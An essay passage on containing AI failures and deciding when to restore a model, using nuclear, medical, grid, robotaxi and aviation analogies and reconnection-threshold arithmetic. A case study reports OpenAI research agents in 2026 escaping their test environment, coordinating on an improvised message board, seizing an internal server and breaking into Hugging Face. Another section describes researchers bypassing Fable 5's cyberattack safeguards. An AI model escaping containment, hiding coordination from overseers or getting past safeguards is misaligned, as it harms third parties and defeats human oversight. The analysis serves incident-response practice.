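A stopped car may be unlikely to hit anyone, but it can still endanger others if it blocks a junction and delays a fire engine. As the blackout went on, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. A car parked out of the way is much closer to a minimal risk condition than one stopped in a traffic lane.

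Afterwards Waymo announced a software update to help its cars cross dark junctions more decisively, and changes to its emergency procedures and first-responder training. The update reduces the need for remote help instead of adding workers who would be idle on most days. That is sensible if the cars handle dark junctions well, but it also removes some human checks that might catch a bad decision.

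In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could put out the traffic lights, cut the phone network and block the roads to the depots. The cars would then have to make way for ambulances without remote help, and some would have to stay parked until someone could reach them.

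## Setting priorities when the cause is unknown

An operator can contain a failure and start a fallback without knowing the cause. It then has to decide which problem to deal with next and when to trust the model again, often long before investigators have finished. Nuclear plant operators, trauma teams and power grid operators all set priorities before they have a diagnosis. AI operators can borrow most of their methods, but not for deciding when to reconnect the model, because a faulty model can do more harm than no model.

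### Three Mile Island

At 4:00 am on 28 March 1979, equipment failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that human errors then made the accident much worse. A relief valve had opened to let off pressure and stuck open, and the reactor was losing cooling water through it. But staff relied on a gauge that measured the level in a separate tank, where the water was rising towards the open valve, so they thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Over the next few hours, part of the core melted.

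A light on the control panel also misled them. It showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and staff took it to mean that the valve had closed. An uptime monitor can similarly mislead an AI operator when a model is running but producing wrong outputs.

Each of the plant's emergency procedures covered a particular kind of accident. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that workers had to diagnose the cause before they knew which steps to take. Even a correct diagnosis didn't help much if the steps called for equipment that was broken or unavailable.

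Following symptoms can also mislead staff. Samsinn Wikis' *Operating experience*, an anonymous web page about the accident, points out that staff did respond to a symptom, the high water level. Their procedures assumed that this reading meant one type of accident, and this time it didn't. The industry's later procedures therefore start from what the plant must keep doing, such as cooling the core, and use several instruments to check whether it is still doing it.

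### The critical safety functions

A critical safety function is something a nuclear plant must keep doing to avoid releasing radiation, whatever has broken. The emergency guidelines for Westinghouse reactors date from the early 1980s and rank six of these functions.

| Rank | Function | What staff check | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the chain reaction stopped | Neutron detectors | A running reactor produces far more heat than the emergency cooling can remove |
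| 2 | Cool the core | Thermometers above the fuel | Most of the radioactive material is in the fuel, which melts if it overheats |
| 3 | Carry the heat away | Water level and flow in the steam generators | Cooling water stops working if it can't pass its heat on |
| 4 | Keep the reactor vessel intact | Pressure, and how fast the temperature is falling | A cracked vessel can't hold cooling water |
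| 5 | Keep the containment building sealed | Pressure and radiation inside it | The building is the last barrier if the others fail |
| 6 | Keep the right amount of water in the system | Water level in the tank that misled staff in 1979 | A dangerous shortage would already have shown up under core cooling |

Staff answer a few yes-or-no questions about each function to assign it a colour. Red means an extreme threat, orange a severe one, yellow a minor departure from normal, and green means the function is working. Staff deal with every red before any orange, and use the ranking only to choose between functions of the same colour. A red for the containment building therefore comes before an orange for core cooling, even though core cooling ranks higher. Without this rule, engineers following a strict ranking of life safety, utilities and commerce would fix a slow hospital printer before a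 failing water system.

Staff keep repeating the checks because protecting one function can endanger another. For example, pouring cold water into a reactor cools the core but can also crack a hot vessel under high pressure.

Some of the crew still try to identify the accident and follow a procedure written for it, because that is usually quicker and does less damage to the plant. Someone else keeps checking the six functions, and if one turns red, the crew drops the specific procedure and protects that function. A wrong diagnosis then wastes time but shouldn't lead to the loss of the core.

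Procedures like these require a lot of analysis beforehand, because someone has to work out which actions are safe across many possible accidents. According to NRC's *Task I.C Operating Procedures*, the US nuclear regulator's programme after the accident included its own analyses of selected disturbances to check the methods reactor makers used to write emergency procedures. Nobody has analysed the failure modes of language models nearly as thoroughly.

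An ambulance service could still write a short list for its dispatch model. The one below is invented.

| Rank | Function | Sign that it is failing | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every emergency call gets an ambulance | A call waits more than two minutes for a crew | Assign crews by phone and paper map |
| 2 | No crew gets a dangerous instruction | A crew arrives at the wrong address, or dispatchers reject two suggestions in an hour | Hide the suggestions |
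| 3 | The model acts only where it has permission | Records change and no dispatcher changed them | Remove its tools and replace its passwords |
| 4 | Records match reality | Crews' positions on the screen differ from what they report by radio | Confirm positions by radio |
| 5 | Investigators can find out what happened | Logs stop or have gaps | Copy what is left to another system |

Dispatchers can take all these first actions without knowing whether the cause is a server bug, a bad update or an attack. The order of the first two matters, because hiding the suggestions before anyone is ready to use the phones could leave callers without an ambulance.

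How well the list works depends on how well dispatchers can see the signs. A reactor has instruments for each of its functions, and software updates don't change its physics. A model that kept sending the second-nearest ambulance would trigger nothing in the table, although some patients would die because of the delay. The service would need regular tests to catch this error.

### Treating the greatest threat first

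Trauma teams also work through a fixed list. Advanced Trauma Life Support, a course run by the American College of Surgeons, teaches doctors to treat the greatest threat to life first and to give necessary treatment even without a diagnosis. They check the airway, breathing, circulation, and the brain and nerves, in that order, then undress the patient to look for other injuries. They leave the full examination until later. A doctor clears a blocked airway before she knows whether the patient fell off a roof or was hit by a car. If the patient gets worse, she starts again from the airway.

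The order roughly follows how fast each problem kills, with some exceptions. Military medics, for example, often treat massive bleeding before the airway, because a torn leg artery can kill within minutes.

When several functions fail and nobody has reliable harm rates, an AI operator can apply the same idea by ranking them by how long each can go wrong before someone suffers irreversible harm. Suppose a hospital's model checks doses, drafts discharge letters and plans beds. A wrong dose can kill within the hour. A wrong letter might kill in a few days, if a family doctor keeps prescribing a drug the hospital had stopped. Bed planning can usually wait until the next morning, unless the emergency department is full.

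Trauma doctors can act before a diagnosis partly because many of their first steps do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary. Pressing on a wound, for example, does almost no harm even if the bleeding would have stopped by itself. Switching off an AI dosing assistant is similarly low-risk when pharmacists are ready to take over, but switching it back on before the cause of the failure is known could harm patients.

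### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. Nearly all of Spain had electricity again by the next morning, but the official investigation took almost eleven months to establish the cause.

The sequence below comes mostly from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, and the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025). S&P Global reported the figure for the early evening.

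| Local time | What came back |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | The first high-voltage line from France |
| 13:04 | The link from Morocco |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power |
| 14:46 | Outside power at all of Spain's nuclear plants, by the government's account |
| 15:14 | The first Spanish thermal power station |
| 17:49 | A connection between two separately powered areas of northern Spain |
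| 18:36 | The first line from Spain to Portugal |
| After 19:00 | A fifth of Spanish demand |
| 22:30 to 23:30 | About half of Spanish demand |
| 00:22 | Portugal's whole transmission grid |
| About 04:00 | Spain's whole transmission grid |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish supply |

Engineers first restored what the rest of the grid needed. They built small powered areas, called islands, around the links to other countries and the hydroelectric plants. Once an island was stable, they added gas-fired power stations and customers in steps, because connecting a whole city to a small island at once could have made it collapse. They joined the islands when they were large enough.

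They could follow this technical order because the places where losing power was most dangerous had fallbacks. Catalan News' *Civil Protection Service says electrical power returns to 63% of Catalonia* (2025) quotes a Catalan official saying the region's hospitals were operating without any recorded problems. Nuclear reactors need electricity for cooling even after they shut down, and diesel generators supplied it. At the Trillo plant, one generator failed to start, but another took over automatically.

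It is unclear how long the nuclear plants depended on their generators. The government's report says that all of them had confirmed outside power by 14:46, just over two hours after the collapse. But the *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) from CSN, Spain's nuclear regulator, says it took between 5 and 15 hours to return. The two reports may count different stages of reconnection. The regulator concluded that the generators had kept the plants safe.

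Many restoration attempts failed, and engineers had to repeat steps many times. CSN attributes this to procedures that assumed a local failure with a working grid nearby. The southern island had to start again after the link from Morocco dropped out at 14:34. Portugal's two self-starting plants succeeded only after earlier attempts had failed. *Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, an account by the electricity company Endesa, describes staff travelling to substations in Andalusia that they could no longer control remotely.

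At about 18:00, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that work to restore power was under way but that the cause of the blackout was still unknown. The first detailed account took seven weeks. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, said in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that a major incident normally starts with a short circuit or some other clear event, but that it had found none in this case. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), published that October, announced a detailed factual account but left the root causes for a final report.

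ENTSO-E (2026) published that report on 20 March 2026, 326 days after the blackout, so finding the causes took more than 400 times as long as restoring the power. "There is no single cause," Damian Cortinas of ENTSO-E said at its release, according to Euronews (2026). The report attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including swings in power flow, weak voltage control, and power stations disconnecting themselves, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more to disconnect.

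That comparison slightly understates how much engineers knew, since the June account already described much of the voltage problem. But even seven weeks would have been far too long to leave two countries without electricity.

### Running with precautions

From 30 April, Red Eléctrica ran Spain's grid under stricter safety standards, which it calls reinforced operation. According to Ara's *Red Eléctrica estimates the cost of reinforcing the electrical system* (2025), this mostly meant keeping more than twenty gas-fired plants ready to start at any time. It had cost €317 million by mid-October, or nearly €2 million a day.

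The precaution made sense before the cause was known, because standby plants help with several kinds of trouble, including a surge in demand or a loss of voltage control. It also fitted the day's events. Shortly before the collapse, controllers had decided to start a gas plant in the south to steady the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start and the grid failed first.

But the precaution has been hard to end. Redeia (2026), Red Eléctrica's parent company, says the precaution will continue until the approved measures are in place and it is more certain that companies will comply. In June 2026, Energy Connects' *EU Calls on Spain to Cut Gas Use for Stability Post-Blackout* reported that it was still unclear when that would happen. A consultant quoted in the article expected the precaution to last partly for political reasons, with an election due in 2027.

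A hospital that reconnects its dosing assistant and has a pharmacist check every suggestion faces the same difficulty. No manager wants to be blamed for removing the check if a patient dies soon afterward. It is easier to decide at the start when the check will end, such as after 2,000 consecutive suggestions without a dangerous error, than to argue about it six months later.

### Why a model is different from a power line

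When an attempt to restore power failed in Andalusia, people went without electricity for some hours longer, but few were worse off than before the attempt. Restoring power can occasionally be dangerous, for example when a fallen wire becomes live or a surge damages equipment, which is why crews make wires safe first. Otherwise the main danger is the lack of electricity, so engineers have good reason to keep trying.

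An AI model can be the source of the danger, so before reconnecting one, the operator has to weigh the harm of doing without it against the harm of running a faulty model. These are the same two harms the operator estimated when setting its restoration order.

Let *p* be the chance that the fault remains, *f* the hourly harm of staying on the fallback, and *m* the hourly harm of a faulty model. Assume for now that a sound model does no harm. Staying on the fallback costs *f* an hour for certain. Reconnecting costs *m* an hour if the fault remains and nothing if it has gone, which averages *p* × *m*. Reconnecting is better when

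*p* × *m* < *f*, or *p* < *f*/*m*.

Suppose ambulance dispatch and customer chat run on the same model, which has failed for unknown reasons. As in the earlier example with six services, dispatching by phone causes 2 points of harm an hour, and having no chat causes 1. The harm rates for a faulty model were not in that example, and they are also invented.

| | Ambulance dispatch | Customer chat |
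|---|---|---|
| Hourly harm on the fallback | 2 | 1 |
| Hourly harm of a faulty model | 40 | 2 |
| Reconnect if the chance of a remaining fault is below | 5% | 50% |
| Average hourly harm after reconnecting at a 20% chance | 8 | 0.4 |
| Decision at 20% | Stay on the phones | Reconnect |

At 20%, chat gets the model back first and dispatch stays manual. Callers got their fallback first, and it is now safer for them than the model, so this order doesn't neglect them even though most people would rank dispatch above chat. Running the model in chat might also provide some evidence about the fault, though a model that confuses street names could answer questions about parcels for weeks without anyone noticing the fault.

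Doctors have used this kind of threshold for decades. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer showed that a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should treat the patient if the chance of disease is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *C* is the cost of treating someone who doesn't. Keeping the model off can be thought of as the treatment. *B* is then *m* − *f*, the loss avoided if the fault remains, and *C* is *f*, the loss incurred if the fault has gone. The threshold is therefore *f*/(*m* − *f* + *f*), which is *f*/*m* again.

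*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980) adds the option of testing before deciding whether to treat. If the chance of disease is very low or very high, a test isn't worth its risk, because no likely result would change the decision. In between, the doctor should test first. Likewise, an operator whose estimate is anywhere near the threshold for making a repair should test the repair before deciding.

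### How far to trust the threshold

A better fallback lets an operator keep the model off for longer. If dispatchers had no phones or maps, losing the model would cause 10 points of harm an hour instead of 2, and the threshold for reconnecting it would rise from 5% to 25%. At a 20% chance of a remaining fault, reconnecting the model would then be the least harmful choice, even though it might send ambulances to the wrong streets. To avoid that choice, a dispatch centre has to prepare its fallback before the failure.

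Sound models also make mistakes. If a sound model causes *s* points of harm an hour, the threshold becomes (*f* − *s*)/(*m* − *s*). With *s* at 0.5, the dispatch threshold falls from 5% to about 3.8%. If *s* is greater than *f*, the fallback causes less harm than even a sound model, and the operator should review its reasons for using the model.

The harm of a faulty model is the hardest number to estimate when nobody knows what the fault is. For dispatch, any figure from 10 to 160 gives a threshold of 20% or less, so a manager who believes that *p* is a little above 20% can keep the model off without a more exact figure. The decision about chat depends more on the estimate. If the faulty chatbot might promise refunds the company can't afford, or encourage a desperate customer to hurt himself, its harm rate might be 8 instead of 2. The threshold would then fall to 12.5%, and chat would have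 to stay off too.

The calculation also assumes that nobody would notice if a reconnected model were still faulty. Suppose the dispatch centre expects to rely on its phones for another week, which would cause 336 points of harm. If it reconnects a faulty model and dispatchers notice after 24 hours, the week's total is 1,248 points, including the harm from using the phones for the rest of the week. The threshold is then 336/1,248, or about 27%. If they noticed after two hours, it would be about 82%.

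These higher figures are a good reason to monitor closely, but not to hurry. Dispatchers would probably notice a wrong address within minutes, but they might never notice a poor choice of ambulance. A manager who thinks a model is more likely than not to be faulty should test it on last month's calls rather than on people who are calling for an ambulance.

She still needs an estimate of *p*, and she can make a rough one without knowing the cause. Going back to a version that ran for six months without this fault lowers *p* considerably, provided nothing else has changed. Adding a line to the prompt on a guess lowers it much less. The record of earlier repairs also helps, but it is weak evidence. To show from the record alone that the failure rate is below 5%, at 95% confidence, an operator would need 59 successful repairs in a row.

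So a high-risk service with a 5% threshold can rarely reconnect based on its engineers' general track record alone. The engineers need evidence about this particular fault, and dispatchers will keep working by phone until the engineers have it.

### OpenAI's restart in July 2026

OpenAI's response to its agents' misbehaviour in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented case of restarting too soon. The system was for internal research, not for customers, and its agents were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August report, and Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) confirms the two public disclosures.

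| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off. On-call staff trace it to a cyber test and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software server. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
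| 6 July | A rebuilt server starts work, with the known weaknesses blocked |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert goes off. Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and cuts the research environment's network access |
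| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with the family of models involved |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |

The agents got back onto the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server started. Responders had taken care with the repair on 6 July. They had preserved the old server's storage, closed the weaknesses they had found and reported one to the software's maker. Three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed.

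However, the responders had diagnosed how the agents took over the server, not why agents kept trying to get past their limits. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response didn't yet appreciate the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. After the responders fixed the one cause they had found, the behaviour continued by another route.

A symptom-based procedure might have helped. The warnings in May, June and July had different technical explanations, but each involved agents acting outside the limits of their task. A rule that any such behaviour stops the tests until someone senior approves a restart would have applied each time, even if nobody had seen how the three events were connected.

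The on-call staff's decisions are partly defensible. A test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so most alerts from it are presumably harmless, and stopping every test at every alert would soon have halted the research. OpenAI says that some of the early signals look like reasons to respond sooner only in hindsight. This excuses the decision on 27 June better than the one on 7 July, when responders already knew that agents had gained administrator control of a real server, which is hard to mistake for part of the exercise.

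The reconnection threshold also favours waiting. No patient or customer depended on the tests, so the fallback was to pause them. Pausing delays research, including research on safeguards, and OpenAI could reasonably count that as a harm. But if a day's delay does 1 unit of harm and a day of agents loose on the internet does 500, OpenAI should have resumed only if the chance of a remaining fault was below 0.2%, and nobody could have been that confident a day after rebuilding the server.

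On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. This time responders put containment first and began stopping the tests within about five and a half hours, before they had connected the activity to the break-in.

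They then widened the containment in steps as they learned more, taking the broadest measure six days after the alert. Because so little depended on the model, OpenAI could have started with the broadest measure and relaxed it later. A wide shutdown is also harder to complete than to order, and on 29 July staff found one more version of the model still running and shut it down.

OpenAI decides separately when each kind of work can resume, with conditions on network access, monitoring and review, rather than setting a single date for everything. It didn't automatically clear even the less risky cyber tests. Work that needs no network access could therefore resume well before another test of hacking ability.

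## Returning the model to service

A hospital can leave a faulty dosing assistant off for weeks while pharmacists do its work, but the pharmacists will get tired, and managers will want the overtime to end. Testing the repair helps the hospital better estimate how likely it is that the fault is still there, and returning the assistant to service in small steps limits the harm if the fault remains.

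### What to show and who decides

Before it sees any test results, the hospital should write down its criteria for returning the assistant to service. Otherwise it may choose tests because the repaired assistant passes them. The criteria might require that the assistant now gives the right dose for the prescriptions that went wrong, that the repair hasn't made other answers worse, that staff would notice within an hour if the fault came back, and that the off switch works. The Coalition for Secure AI includes verification criteria, approvals, a phased return and closer monitoring among its recovery tasks, but each organisation has to decide the details.

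The plan below is invented. It assumes 200 suggestions an hour, and a failure means a suggestion that could seriously injure a patient.

| Stage | Who sees the suggestions | Evidence needed to move on | Who approves the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved cases | Engineers and one pharmacist | Each prescription that failed gets a safe dose 30 times in a row | Chief pharmacist |
| Shadow running | Reviewers only; pharmacists decide every dose without it | 30,000 live prescriptions without a failure, which takes about six days | Chief pharmacist and medical director |
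| One ward | Ward staff, after a pharmacist has checked each suggestion | 2,000 suggestions without a failure, which takes about eight days | Chief pharmacist and medical director |
| All wards | All staff, with pharmacists checking a random tenth | Four weeks without a failure | Chief pharmacist, who then ends the extra checks |

A failure at any stage sends the assistant back to the first one, and any duty pharmacist can turn it off without asking permission. Staff need written authority to reverse a return, because organisations tend to specify only the authority to proceed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how a typical AI developer governs its internal use of models, using published frameworks and laws. The reconstruction includes a named official who could expand a model's deployment before a full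 audit, but nobody with a matching power to cut it back. Developers may have given someone that power without publishing it.

The assistant must also stay the same throughout a stage. Lonkar points out that if it changes, staff are no longer watching the system that passed the earlier tests. A hospital that rents its model should therefore ask the developer to keep the version fixed. For an agent that can change records, Lonkar suggests running it in shadow mode or requiring approval for each action, because it could do permanent damage even at 1% of its normal workload.

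### How much testing is enough

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. When each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials, and more if any trial fails.

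| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 77,500 |

A developer with a million requests a day can get 30,000 trials in three days by sending 1% of them to the repaired model, a method called a canary release. The hospital handles only 4,800 prescriptions a day, so reaching 30,000 trials this way would take 625 days. Its plan instead uses shadow running, in which the assistant works on every live prescription but no one treating a patient sees its suggestions.

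Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the model is used and how much harm a failure does. At that rate, the developer could still have 100 failures a day, and the hospital about one every two days. That is too many for the hospital if nobody checks the doses, so a pharmacist still has to review the riskiest ones.

Returning a model to service in small stages helps mainly because people take time to notice a failure. Suppose a repaired model still gets 1% of requests wrong, and staff need an hour to notice and switch it off. If the model handles 1% of a million daily requests, it gives about four wrong answers in that hour, compared with more than 400 if it handles all of them.

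A team can also pass the test by chance if it repeats it enough times. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. If engineers ran the test 14 times, making only ineffective changes between runs, they would have about an even chance of at least one clean run. They should therefore report every attempt. Lonkar also requires new test cases after each change, because engineers may have fitted the repair to the old ones.

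### When clean results mislead

The 3/*n* rule applies only to the conditions tested. A canary that runs from Monday to Wednesday cannot detect a fault that appears when weekend staff use different order forms, however many requests it covers.

A model with a low average failure rate can also fail every time for a rare group of patients. Suppose one prescription in 20,000 is for a very premature baby, and the assistant gets every one of those wrong. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000, which meets the hospital's target. A test of 30,000 prescriptions has a 22% chance of including no such baby. The hospital should test dangerous groups separately, and 300 premature-baby cases without an error would put the failure rate for that group below 1%.

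Failures can also cluster by user, as they did in Anthropic's 2025 routing fault. If 30,000 requests come from 3,000 conversations and the fault affects whole conversations, the test has only 3,000 independent trials. It then supports a much weaker claim, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 conversations.

The grader may also be wrong. Lonkar simulated an approval process for updates to an AI agent, in which a good update raised the true average score by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. Updates passed if the evidence showed a gain of at least 0.05. Each simulated campaign had ten updates, each with an even chance of being harmful. When the grader scored updates 0.25 too high, a harmful update looked like a gain of 0.15, and at least one harmful update passed in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns should have had no harmful updates, so the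 process seems to have approved at least one in every campaign that had any.

Increasing the number of test cases per update from 5,000 to 80,000 didn't change the result, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score. With a smaller bias of 0.10, no harmful update passed.

Lonkar proposes comparing the grader with a more trusted one on a separate sample and subtracting the difference. With this correction, no harmful update passed in these simulations, but with 5,000 cases the process also held back between a quarter and a half of the good updates. In another simulation, where the comparison sample showed a bias of only 0.05 when the real bias was 0.25, at least one harmful update passed in each of the 3,000 campaigns.

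These are invented numbers in a statistical model, and Lonkar doesn't claim to have tested a real agent, but the mechanism is simple enough to take seriously. If the hospital uses a second AI model to mark the doses, pharmacists should re-mark a random sample without seeing its marks. The sample must come from the same wards and weeks as the test, or it may miss the cases the second model gets wrong.

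### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, Anthropic had to repair three overlapping faults while keeping Claude in service. The first was a routing fault. Changes on 25 and 26 August added two more: a bad setting that caused stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's responses, and a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most likely next word when a model generated text.

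Each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect them to that day's routine traffic change. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, while others saw nothing unusual.

Anthropic normally tries changes on a small group of users first, but this didn't catch the faults. Such a test can miss a fault that affects few answers. Suppose the test covers 10,000 answers, and users complain about 5% of sound answers and half of faulty ones. A fault in 0.8% of answers would raise the number of complaints from about 500 to 536, but chance alone often moves the total by 20 or more. If 16% of answers were faulty, the worst hourly rate for the routing fault, there would be about 1,220 complaints.

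An earlier workaround had also hidden the compiler bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 after finding that a model occasionally dropped the most likely word. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix what they took to be the root cause, then removed the workaround, and the deeper compiler bug began to affect answers. A team that thinks it has found the cause should first test the repair without the workaround on a small share of requests, and keep the workaround for the rest until the repair has worked for a while.

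| Fault | How Anthropic ended it | What supported the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Corrected the routing rules, with a fix from 4 September | Anthropic had identified the faulty rule |
| Stray characters | Rolled back the setting on 2 September | A new test looks for unexpected characters before each release |
| Overlooked words | Rolled back the code for one model on 4 September and another on 12 September, then switched to an exact method | Engineers had a short program that reproduced the bug |

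A program that reproduces a bug gives engineers a much better check than a general test, because they can see it fail before the repair and succeed afterwards. Anthropic's engineers couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, so a passing test would have shown very little. They rolled that model back as a precaution.

Anthropic declared success too early. Its 9 September notice, quoted in Willison (2025), listed two of the problems as resolved. On 12 September, the company reported on its status page that the second problem also affected another model, Opus 3. It then monitored for five more days before closing the incident. According to its later account, the routing fix did not finish rolling out on its own platform until 16 September, a week after the notice. An operator that relied on the notice could have reconnected a model that was still faulty.

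Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and it planned to run quality checks continuously on the live service. Such checks matter more after a model returns to service than before, because they also cover conditions that nobody thought to test.

### Three suspensions compared

Claude stayed in use throughout the 2025 faults. In three other cases the system stopped, and someone had to decide when it could restart.

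| System | Time out of service | Did anyone know the cause? | What changed before the return | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | About 18 days | Yes, a way round its safeguards | A new filter | US government and Anthropic |
| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | Driverless rides never came back | Mostly | Software, managers, and human drivers in the cars | Cruise, with state regulators |
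| Boeing 787, 2013 | About three months | No | Batteries, chargers and a protective enclosure | Aviation regulators |

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

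Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding didn't justify a recall. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws and that the same standard would halt almost every new release. It later reported that even a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If so, the suspension did little to limit attackers. The government's side is harder to assess because its order gave no specific details of the concern.

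The order also didn't specify what Anthropic would have to show to get the model back. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and a government testing centre examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre agreed that they were extremely strong. The government then lifted the restrictions, as TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* also reports. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after an approval on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with cloud suppliers to follow.

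Blocking 99% of attempts would be weak protection if attackers could keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, they would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice someone making 100 attempts. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, and these then go to an older model.

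Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a scale for such bypasses. It rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Agreeing on a scale like this in advance could help governments and developers decide when to suspend a model and what would be enough to bring it back.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over for safety and dragged her about six metres, injuring her further.

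California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because regulators said the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. It also recalled 950 of them to change how they behave after a crash. The chief executive resigned in November.

Cruise began its return in Phoenix in April 2024 with people driving the cars. In May the cars started driving themselves again with a human ready to take over, and Cruise later added other cities. It never resumed carrying passengers without a driver, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

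Cruise's sequence was sensible, since a human driver can prevent many crashes while the software accumulates miles. But it couldn't prove much about how often the cars would kill someone. US traffic has roughly one death per 100 million miles, so showing a lower rate would take about 300 million miles without a death. Before the crash, Cruise's cars had driven around five million miles without a driver. Ordinary driving therefore can't show that a company's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, though the company can test a specific repair with simulations and with dummies on a closed track.

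The software was not the only reason for the suspension. A regulator that doubts an operator's account of the failure has little reason to accept the operator's evidence about the repair, so withholding a damaging video or log can lengthen a suspension.

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s within ten days. The failures released flammable fluid, heat and smoke, according to *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, issued by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The FAA grounded the country's 787s on 16 January. Boeing had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but both failures happened before the fleet had flown 100,000.

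The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the aircraft returned to service after three months, while investigators were still looking for the cause. Airlines had to replace the batteries and chargers and seal each battery in a new steel enclosure that vented smoke outside the aircraft. The new design also put more insulation between the battery's cells, so one overheating cell was less likely to set off the next.

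FAA specialists watched Boeing's tests and had to accept the work before a modified US aircraft could return to service, according to Wings Magazine. Regulators then let the aircraft resume normal service. AIN's *Boeing 787 Closes In On Service Re-entry* (2013) reports that the FAA kept the 787's permission to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a suitable airport. The FAA was relying heavily on the new battery box, since a crew with a fire over the Pacific might need three hours to land.

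The box was tested in service the following January, when a battery cell failed on a parked 787 in Tokyo and the damage didn't spread to the other cells. In late 2014, US investigators traced the first fire to a short circuit inside one cell, but they couldn't establish what had caused the short circuit. They also faulted Boeing for not designing the battery to limit the effects of such a failure, something the 2013 changes did.

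### Returning on containment alone

The strongest reason to return a system to service with containment alone is that nobody may ever find the cause. If airlines had waited for a full explanation, the 787 might still be grounded. Containment can also protect against causes nobody has thought of. The 787's steel battery box works much the same way whether a cell fails from a manufacturing flaw or overcharging.

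Containment can also be easier to test than a low failure rate. A few deliberate fires are enough to show that a box can hold a battery fire, but showing that a battery fails less than once in 10 million flight hours would take about 30 million hours without a failure.

However, a battery holds a limited amount of energy, and engineers know roughly how it can escape. A language model's mistakes can affect the outside world through any answer it gives or tool it uses. Unlike batteries, agents may also find their own way around a barrier, as OpenAI's did soon after the restart in July 2026.

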